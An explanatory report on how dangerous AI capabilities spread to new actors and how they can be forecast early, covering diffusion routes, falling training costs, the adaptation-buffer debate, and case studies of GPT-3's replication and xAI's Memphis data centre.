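# Early warning of dangerous AI capabilities spreading to new actors

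## What a warning of capability diffusion must deliver

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the actors who first had it to others. One company trains a model that can do something no earlier model could. Months or years later, other companies, governments and individuals can do it too, because somebody published, rebuilt or stole the model, or copied its behaviour. Most of this spread is harmless, and much of it is welcome. It becomes a security problem when the capability is dangerous, meaning it could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by hacking computer networks autonomously or making a pathogen.

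On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave about 50 industry partners access under the name Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first. That head start lasts until somebody else has an equivalent model, and defenders want to know when that will be. Researchers and governments try to estimate this from purchases of AI chips, research papers, hiring, model releases, export records, traffic to AI services and the results of capability tests.

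### How capabilities spread

Ben Cottier studied the spread of language models like OpenAI's GPT-3 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing artifact, meaning any product of AI research, such as a trained model, its training code, a dataset or an algorithm. Reproducing an artifact counts as acquiring it, so diffusion can happen without anyone handing anything over. Some routes of diffusion are much faster than others, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives dated examples of several.

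Open release is usually the quickest way for a capability to spread. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Such a model is called open-weight, while a closed model can be used only through an interface its developer controls. The chipmaker Nvidia released StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with faces it had generated turned up later that year.

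Replication means training a copy from scratch. Rethink Priorities' companion summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, defines it strictly, requiring an identical architecture and benchmark results within 2% of the original. By a looser definition, a group of outside researchers replicated AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold in November 2022, two years after DeepMind announced the protein-structure model. Incremental research produces a comparable or better model through a small change to a known method, without aiming for a copy. In independent discovery, two actors reach the same result separately, usually from the same earlier work. Such discoveries limit what secrecy can achieve. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had kept its key papers to itself, another actor would have made the same discoveries in about six months.

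Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 trying to recreate it this way. Actors can also obtain a model through theft or a leak, without doing any research. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical.

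An actor who wants a capability can try several of these routes at once, and gets it when the first one succeeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each route j delivers the capability at a constant average rate λⱼ per year, independently of the others. The rates then add up to a total λ, and the expected wait is 1/λ. Four routes that would each take four years on average therefore take an average of one year together. If an observer watches only one of those four routes for early warning, the capability will arrive first by an unwatched route three times out of four.

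### Building, running and using

New actors may gain the ability to build a model, to run a copy of it, or only to use it through an interface. Building is by far the most expensive. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so many more actors could misuse such a model than could make one.

Building a large model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and experienced staff, and outsiders can often observe some of that months before the model exists. Running a copy takes only the weights and enough hardware. A website can count downloads, but nobody can count the copies made afterwards. When someone uses a model through a provider's interface, the provider can see the account, payment and log of requests, and can cut the user off, but outside observers see almost nothing.

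A diffusion event is the dated moment when a new actor or the public gains a capability that others already had. Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: its announcement, hosted access, publication of the weights, and the day a given actor can actually deploy it. Any of the last three can be a diffusion event. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot opened access to its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its guidance recommends a linked system of at least 64 AI accelerators, so a small group without such hardware could use the model on the first date and download it on the second, but might still be unable to run it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert argued that far fewer actors can run a very large model than can download it. A wave of vulnerability disclosures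 in October 2026 later led him to reopen the wider question of open models and hacking. Not every model has this gap between download and use. The smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Indicators and what they observe

An indicator is an observable quantity or event that helps people estimate whether diffusion is coming or has happened. A leading indicator changes before diffusion happens, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. Lead time is the interval between an indicator's signal and the event it points to. Reporting delay is the interval between an event and its appearance in a tracker.

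OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had Gopher, the first rival model to surpass it, by December 2020, but announced it only in December 2021. The GPT-3 paper was thus a leading indicator of Gopher, with a lead time of seven months, and the Gopher announcement was a lagging indicator, with a reporting delay of a year.

A warning is a hit if the predicted event happens and a false alarm if it doesn't, and an event that nobody warned of is a miss. Reporting delays make these hard to score. A warning in May 2020 that a rival would surpass GPT-3 by the end of the year would have been a hit, but for nearly all of 2021 the public evidence would have made it look like a false alarm. Misses are even harder to count, because an actor who has stolen a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

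Five families of signals recur in the cases from 2020 to 2026. They bear on different stages of building a model:

| Signal | Stage | What an observer cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute purchases | A developer gathers chips, before training | What the chips are for; how much the developer rents elsewhere |
| Export data | Chips or chipmaking equipment cross a border, before training | Which developer ends up with them; domestic production |
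| Hiring | A developer assembles a team, before and during training | Skills the team already has |
| Publications | Researchers describe methods or results, often after the work is done | Anything the developer withholds |
| Model releases | A finished model reaches users | Models that stay inside the company |

Cottier names compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent as four inputs to AI development. Purchases and export records cover compute, hiring covers talent, and publications cover insights. None of these sources covers data well. That gap may matter little for language models, because data cost far less to acquire than compute in the GPT-3 era.

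The earliest signals are also the most ambiguous. A large chip order may come a year before a model, but it does not show whether the model will be any good. The model's release does show this, but by then it is too late for a warning. An actor who copies a model through distillation or theft can skip most of the buying and hiring that would provide early signals, so monitors must also rely on traffic to AI services and tests of finished models.

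### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

Even without releases or theft, a capability gets cheaper to build. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, and let p be the performance of the resulting model. Hardware converts money into operations and algorithms convert operations into performance, so p = f(i). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, which raises f(i) at every level of spending.

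The spending needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Everyone, including the leaders, also gets better performance for the same spending, which they call the performance effect. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it one step later, and an individual reaches it a step after that. By then the large investor has moved well beyond it.

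The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that computing operations per dollar doubled about every two years, while the operations needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the pioneer's budget would match the pioneer's original result in about 22 months, and one with a hundredth would do so in a little over three and a half years. The rates may differ for language models, but the same method of calculation applies.

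The performance effect makes warning easier. New dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first at the frontier (the highest capability of any publicly known model at a given date), where only a few big spenders work, so tests of their models give notice of what others will have later. Specialised biological models, which can need far less compute, are an exception. The access effect makes warning harder. An alarm set at what a capability costs to develop today would, at the ImageNet pace, be set more than three times too high within a year, and smaller developers would reach the capability without triggering it.

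Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. On those tasks the leaders' advantage shrinks as others catch up, so defenders cannot count on having the better model. The basic model of diffusion also assumes that every actor trains its own systems and benefits equally from new methods. In practice, releases, leaks and distillation bring diffusion forward, sometimes to the day a capability first appears. Secrecy delays it. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. A cost trend therefore gives a rough default date, and diffusion could come much earlier or later.

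### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner considers how to use the time before a capability spreads. She starts from the same falling costs. A policy can target the frontier, which stays expensive, or a fixed capability that gets cheaper over time, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities. Toner is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

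Toner objects that such a regime must become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner compares it to one in a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. In AI, Toner writes, work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

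Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier and widely available models as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. For hacking, that might mean training critical infrastructure operators and adding new AI capabilities to defensive software. For biology, it might mean screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

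Toner largely accepts that slowing the spread lengthens the buffer, and favours limited delay along with better forecasts, which lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner. Pilz and colleagues make a similar case for caution, since publishing a model's weights immediately and irreversibly ends what they call the critical period. The disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is mostly about whether delay can be the whole strategy, and for how long.

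It is harder to establish whom a restriction delays. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best and whose safeguards they can remove, so restricting closed models mainly deprives defenders. According to Commey, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes at a faster average rate. Commey's illustrative delays are 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders, but nobody has measured either. Even if sophisticated attackers do find substitutes faster, that would not prove that release is better, because opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes to the capability, gain almost all of it from release.

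Giving defenders the model first avoids part of this dilemma. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) finds in a game-theoretic model that equal access for both sides does not help the defender, while early access for the defender alone does. The paper also cites Mozilla, which used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. Less targeted restrictions can affect defenders too. According to Lawfare, the US government banned worldwide access to Mythos in 2026 and lifted the ban only at the end of June.

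### Lead time against defence time

Suppose an observable event, such as a chip order, happens at time s, a tracker shows it after a reporting delay r, and the capability reaches the new actor at time E. The lead time is L = E − s − r. Defenders need time D to decide what to do, build the defence and get it into use, so the warning can help them prepare in time only if L is greater than D. Even then, people may ignore a warning that is vague or comes from a source with many false alarms.

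D depends heavily on the defender. In software, vendors commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, with a possible 30-day extension. Epoch AI researcher Alexander Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. So a vendor who hears of a new capability when it first appears at the frontier and starts work at once should have time to fix a known flaw before open-weight models catch up.

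The vendor's customers are in a worse position, because a fix protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organisations that have old custom-built code and slow, bureaucratic procedures for installing fixes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) finds that defenders often adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers. A fix can also help the attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used about $1,000 of computing to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on Firefox.

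Some defences take far longer to put in place than a software update. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. If the buffer before the capability spreads is seven months, a capability test at the frontier comes too late for a defender who needs two years. That defender has to act on earlier, more ambiguous signals, such as chip purchases or forecasts, and accept more false alarms.

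Comparing average times also makes the defender's position look safer than it is. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose deployment takes six months on average, the release comes after six months, and attackers need Commey's illustrative 1.05 years on average. If deployment and substitution both happen at constant average rates, defenders finish in time about 52% of the time. Cancelling the public release raises that to 68%. Keeping the release date and halving the average deployment time raises it to 74%.

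## GPT-3: cost, skills and publications, 2020–2022

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It sold access to the model through an API but kept the weights private. Over the next two years, other organisations built about a dozen comparable models. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities traces this spread, from when only OpenAI had such a model to when one could be downloaded for free. The spread is unusually well documented because developers still published most of their methods at the time.

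Cottier spent about 500 hours on the work, mostly in 2022, and consulted about 30 experts. The study covers nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it is dense (every parameter takes part in every prediction), learned by predicting text, and used at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Seven of the nine models qualify. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI, does not, but it was the closest an unfunded group had come. Many of Cottier's estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, and all concern one narrow branch of AI.

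### Two years to a public copy

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but did not disclose it at the time. The first public rival was HyperClova, which the South Korean company Naver announced in May 2021. Cottier gives only a 50% chance that it matched GPT-3. Other rivals followed that year from AI21 Labs in Israel, from Microsoft and Nvidia jointly, and from Inspur and Baidu in China. None of these developers made their models' weights widely available.

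In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's standard for an equally good model. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access. Within months, BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. BigScience was an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face started with French state research agencies.

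Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model built between 2020 and 2022 came from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. No university, very small company or state laboratory had built one alone.

The cost had fallen a long way by the time Meta made its copy. The ranges in the table are Cottier's 90% intervals.

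| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain much of the fall in cost. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips behind GPT-3. Meta could also draw on two more years of public research and free software.

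Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million for all its computing could replicate GPT-3 only if it had the staff and hardware of the top three to seven AI labs. With about $10 million, it could afford to make more mistakes and rent chips, and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience training large language models. A monitor who looks only for elite teams would therefore miss a less skilled but well-funded team.

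### What slowed diffusion and what sped it up

Lack of access to compute held developers back most, followed by lack of engineering expertise. Cottier estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with an interval from 3 to 81. Salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people, but the difference in cost shows why most groups never got as far as hiring. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000.

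DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably scaling would improve results. Counting chips or staff would not have revealed that gap, which GPT-3's success closed almost at once. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

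That helps explain why Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up diffusion. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by making the GPT-3 paper dull and skipping the usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. In July 2020 early users showed on Twitter that GPT-3 could write working code, and interest rose sharply. An observer who logged the paper in May would have recorded the right event but would have had trouble judging its effect until July.

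Sponsored computing came second. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, partly to test its own hardware, and French state agencies gave BigScience computing worth about €3 million. An actor's own funds are therefore a poor guide to what it can train.

Open-source software for training large models ranked third. It is part of what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method makes it easier to build a model whose weights have not been released. Meta's copy of GPT-3 drew on several of these resources. Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, code for training one model across many chips, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used. Meta also trained partly on The Pile, a large text collection published by EleutherAI. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer must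 choose before training. Cottier estimates that knowing them saves about 8% of the compute needed for a replication.

A cascade helps weaker developers more than stronger ones. Cottier guessed that open code for training GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks. Cascades are useful for early warning because each piece appears in public on a known date, before the model it makes possible. But thousands of harmless projects use the same tools, so their release is evidence that models have become easier to build but doesn't help predict who will build them.

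### When a small group can afford the run

Cottier's two cost estimates allow a rough forecast. The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, or 2.7 times cheaper each year. If that rate continues, the run costs $12 million divided by 2.7ᵗ after t years, and an actor with budget B can afford it when

t = ln(12,000,000 / B) / ln(2.7).

With $250,000, the wait is ln(48) / ln(2.7), or just under four years from May 2020. That gives a date around May 2024.

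This date is imprecise because it depends on an uncertain estimate of what GPT-3's training run cost. It would be September 2023 if the run cost $33 million, the top of Cottier's interval, and December 2025 if it cost $5 million. A higher original cost gives an earlier date because it implies that costs were falling faster.

The $250,000 also covers only a final training run that works the first time. The same calculation gives mid-2025 if it uses Cottier's totals for whole projects, $49 million and $6 million. It also leaves out skill. Cottier guessed that about 100 more actors would build a GPT-3-like model by August 2024 based on cost alone, then cut the number to 20 because talent was scarce.

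A larger error, in the other direction, makes the formula's date too late. OPT-175B's cost reflects GPT-3's design, which Meta copied, but by 2022 there was a cheaper way to get the same performance. In March of that year, DeepMind published research on its Chinchilla model showing that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a developer who followed this research could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. The final run would then cost about $290,000 on the developer's own hardware, or $960,000 on rented chips. A group with its own hardware and $250,000 could therefore nearly afford the run two years before the formula's date. Anyone who bases a warning on cost should use the cheapest known method and expect a single paper to move the date by years.

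Small groups were training or downloading large language models before either date. EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX-20B by January 2022 with less than a third of GPT-3's compute and almost no money of its own. From mid-2022 anyone could download BLOOM. In early 2023 LLaMA's weights leaked, and the Stanford group made its imitation of ChatGPT for $600. By May 2024 small groups had been able to run a model of GPT-3's class for nearly two years without paying to train one, which also removed most of the reason to replicate GPT-3. Cottier had expected interest in replication to fade as developers released models for more uses and languages. The formula estimates when an actor could build a model, but actors that only want to use one can often get it much sooner.

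### The price of using a model and the cost of training one

In newer estimates, costs fall much faster than 2.7-fold a year, but many of these estimates measure something else. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, which fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

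These are the costs of using a model. If we use 13 instead of 2.7 in the formula, it implies that a developer with $250,000 could have afforded GPT-3's final training run in late 2021. Meta was training its copy of GPT-3 at about that time, at a cost of $1.7 million.

The price of using a model can fall without the model becoming any easier to build. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3 in November 2021 and $20 for the same model in September 2022, a cut that did nothing to help anyone who wanted to build a GPT-3. In March 2023 it offered the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo for $2, so the price of at least GPT-3's performance had fallen 30-fold in under 16 months.

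The price of use depends on how much computing each answer takes, how efficiently the provider runs its chips, and what profit it wants or loss it will accept. The cost of training depends on how many operations the developer needs, what each one costs, and how many attempts fail. The two can move in opposite directions, since a developer can spend more to train a small model for longer so that each answer costs less. More people use models as the price of use falls, while a drop in training costs brings in more developers.

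For training, a better starting point is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number C for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute F by

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. The estimate of how fast b rises comes from the most capable models over time. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the best algorithms for their time, the factor was about 9.

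Chips also get cheaper. If operations per dollar double every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues used, the two trends together cut the cost of training to a fixed level about 8.5-fold a year. Cottier's figures also show a large drop when better methods are included, from $12 million to $290,000 in two years, or about 6.4-fold a year.

The range around Ho and colleagues' central estimate runs from 1 to 50. At the central estimate, an actor with a hundredth of the pioneer's budget can afford the pioneer's result after about two years and two months. At the top of the range this takes 13 months, and at the bottom, where only the chips improve, it takes 13 years. The method also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of training, which Ho and colleagues could not test in detail. Forecasters can use these rates to predict that a capability will become affordable,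 but not yet when.

Estimates of how fast the price of using models is falling also differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark level falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted list prices per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Zhu built a price index for the whole market, like those that statistical agencies use, while Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest options, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

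For misuse, the price of the cheapest adequate model matters more than the typical price, because people with a harmful purpose can choose the cheapest. Epoch AI's rate is therefore more relevant. The price falls fastest when a performance level is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. By that estimate, a capability costs only about a third as much to use three months after it first appears, which is bad for defenders because it is early in any adaptation buffer.

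Spending at the frontier rose while these costs fell. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that the compute cost of training runs rose about threefold a year up to 2022. A monitor who watches only the largest budgets will miss that last year's capabilities are getting cheaper.

### Papers as a signal after developers closed up

Papers gave late warning even when developers published freely. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Both companies seem to have done so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and Cottier thinks both delays slowed diffusion.

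Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. In January 2020 OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more compute. If Cottier is right, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 three months before that paper could have warned an alert reader that somebody would soon build such a model. Trends in training compute gave no better warning. Cottier estimates that they pointed to a model of GPT-3's size in about April 2021, when both GPT-3 and Gopher already existed.

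The delays also distort any measure of how far apart two developers are. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. The two models' papers came out a year and a half apart. A capability lag therefore means little without the dates used to calculate it.

In the 2022 study, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the top three language model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average than in the previous three years, and a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both forecasts look right. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and data in 2023, and Google has kept its leading Gemini models closed. OpenAI did release the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, but it was not one of the company's best models. But two forecasts that depend on the same commercial incentives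 are weak evidence of how accurate Cottier's probabilities are in general.

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and deliberately spread its capabilities. That period runs to late 2027, and the forecast has held so far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Cottier's expectation that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 has held up poorly. Exact copies may be as hard to make, but developers have matched the capabilities of later models much faster than the two years Meta took with GPT-3.

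Closed publication removed much of the information that had made papers useful to observers. The developers of all nine models in the study had disclosed the architecture, training process and hyperparameters, even when they withheld the code and weights. From such a paper, an outsider could work out the compute, estimate the cost and judge who else could afford it. Without those details, even the $12 million at the start of the affordability formula is a guess. Closed publication also limits research on the rates. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all Meta's LLaMA models, and disagreement among the three accounts for much of their range from 1 to 50.

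Gaps in publication also became harder to interpret. When most leading developers published, a long gap was weak evidence that a company had nothing new, though that inference was badly wrong in the case of Gopher. Once developers publish little, a gap is hardly evidence at all. Other sources can provide some of the missing information. Cottier notes a press report from early 2020 that seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the announcement. But leaks are irregular, and a company can plant a rumour more easily than it can fake a detailed technical paper.

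Developers who were trying to catch up had more reason to keep publishing than the leaders did. Papers attract researchers and demonstrate competence, and a developer that is behind has less of a lead to protect. DeepSeek, for example, was still describing its methods in detail when the leading American developers had mostly stopped.

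## xAI: chip purchases and data centres, 2023–2025

A developer that stops publishing papers still needs chips, a building to put them in, and electricity. Outsiders could follow all three at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. xAI released Grok 3 less than two years later, on 17 February 2025. An early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In xAI's own mathematics and science tests, Grok 3 scored about as well as the best public models from OpenAI and Google.

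### Two years of signals

The lead times below run from the day each signal became public, so they already allow for reporting delay.

| Date public | Signal | Lead time before Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | Press reports that Musk is recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI | 24 months |
| 11 April 2023 | Press reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 graphics chips | 22 months |
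| 12 July 2023 | xAI introduces its founding team, with researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | 19 months |
| Early November 2023 | xAI announces its first model, Grok-1 | 15 months |
| 25–26 May 2024 | Press reports a planned 100,000-chip computer; xAI raises $6 billion | 9 months |
| 5 June 2024 | Memphis's chamber of commerce announces the site | 8 months |
| 22 July 2024 | Musk says training has begun in Memphis | 7 months |
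| Late August 2024 | Environmental lawyers report at least 18 gas turbines at the site | 6 months |
| 2 September 2024 | Musk says the 100,000-chip computer, Colossus, is online | 5½ months |
| 7 November 2024 | The Tennessee Valley Authority approves 150 megawatts (MW) of grid power | 3 months |
| January 2025 | xAI applies for a permit to run 15 turbines | about 1 month |

The signals from 2023 showed that Musk wanted to compete, but so did many other well-funded people. The press linked the 10,000 chips to Twitter, which Musk also owned. The first warning specific enough to act on came nine months ahead, in late May 2024, when the public learned how many chips xAI wanted, what they were for and that it had the money to buy them.

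According to the same reports, Musk had told investors that the computer would be running by autumn 2025. Anyone who planned around that date would have expected the model long after it arrived. In July 2024 Musk promised Grok 3 by the end of the year, and it came out about seven weeks after that deadline.

xAI beat its first schedule by moving into an empty appliance factory, where it got the computer running in 122 days. That is very fast. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracks. An observer who waited for a new building to appear in satellite images would have missed this one, because the building was already there.

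Official records appeared even later. xAI ran its gas turbines as temporary equipment without an air permit, and the public learned of them from the Southern Environmental Law Center. The county granted a permit in July 2025, more than four months after Grok 3 came out. Permits usually give earlier warning than this because builders normally need them before starting work.

### From megawatts to training compute

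People who track large computing sites start with company statements and news, then check them against physical evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching news and satellite images for sites, studying permits and company disclosures, and using models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Substations and cooling equipment are visible from above, and their size limits how many chips the site can run.

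Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, use a simple formula to connect chips and power:

peak power = power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE.

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in the servers, such as processors, storage and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. It averaged about 1.12 for AI data centres in 2024. Nvidia's H100, the chip xAI was installing, draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1,590 watts of supply (700 × 2.03 × 1.12).

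Musk's claim of 100,000 chips at the Memphis site was plausible given the power available in August 2024. The local utility could supply about 50 MW, enough for 31,000 H100s, and the turbines could add roughly 100 MW. The combined 150 MW was enough for about 94,000. Checking the claim required both the utility's figure and the lawyers' count of turbines, because the utility's figure alone suggested that Musk had exaggerated threefold.

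Turning chips into training compute requires more assumptions. If N chips each perform c operations per second at best, and the developer achieves a fraction u of that for t seconds, then

F = N × c × u × t.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. With 94,000 chips, 40% utilisation and a 90-day run, the training compute F is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times GPT-3's.

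That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The total would be 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if xAI used half the chips for the run at 30% utilisation for 60 days, and 5 × 10²⁶ if it used all of them at 50% utilisation for 120 days. Satellite images can't narrow this sevenfold range, because the two cases differ only in what happens inside the building. But even the low estimate is more than 200 times GPT-3's compute, so an observer in September 2024 could reasonably have concluded that xAI was able to attempt a frontier model.

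A data centre's computing capacity depends on the type of chip as much as on the power supply. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 MW to its AI hardware. Yet the site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first Memphis site and now the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's in both performance and efficiency, so using the H100 conversion from power to computing capacity would greatly overstate Horinger's capacity.

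### What public trackers cover

The main public record for 2023–2025 is a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues assembled with Epoch AI. They searched the web in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract the names of possible systems, and looked up the details by hand. By March 2025, their leading entry was xAI's Colossus, which had grown to 200,000 chips. They estimated that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 MW of power.

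Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies widely by owner. Compared with public estimates, the dataset includes 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's, as well as fewer than 4% of Google-designed chips. Companies that sell or rent out chips attract customers by describing big installations, but companies that use their chips internally have little reason to do so.

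When a system's starting date is unknown, the dataset also has to rely on the first report of its existence, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. The delay was short for xAI because Musk announced its systems publicly. If an owner didn't publicise its systems, a delay of several months could use up most of a nine-month notice like xAI's.

Epoch AI has since built a second tracker that relies less on what companies choose to announce. It uses satellite images and permits to check capacity and construction independently, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The tracker grew from 13 American sites to 96 sites by 18 November 2026, with 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

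Most of the world's AI chips are still at sites the tracker doesn't cover. In July 2026 it covered just over 60 sites, with capacity equivalent to about 12 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. The other 73% would then be equivalent to about 32 million H100s, more than 300 times what xAI had in September 2024, so a newcomer of that size could easily go unnoticed.

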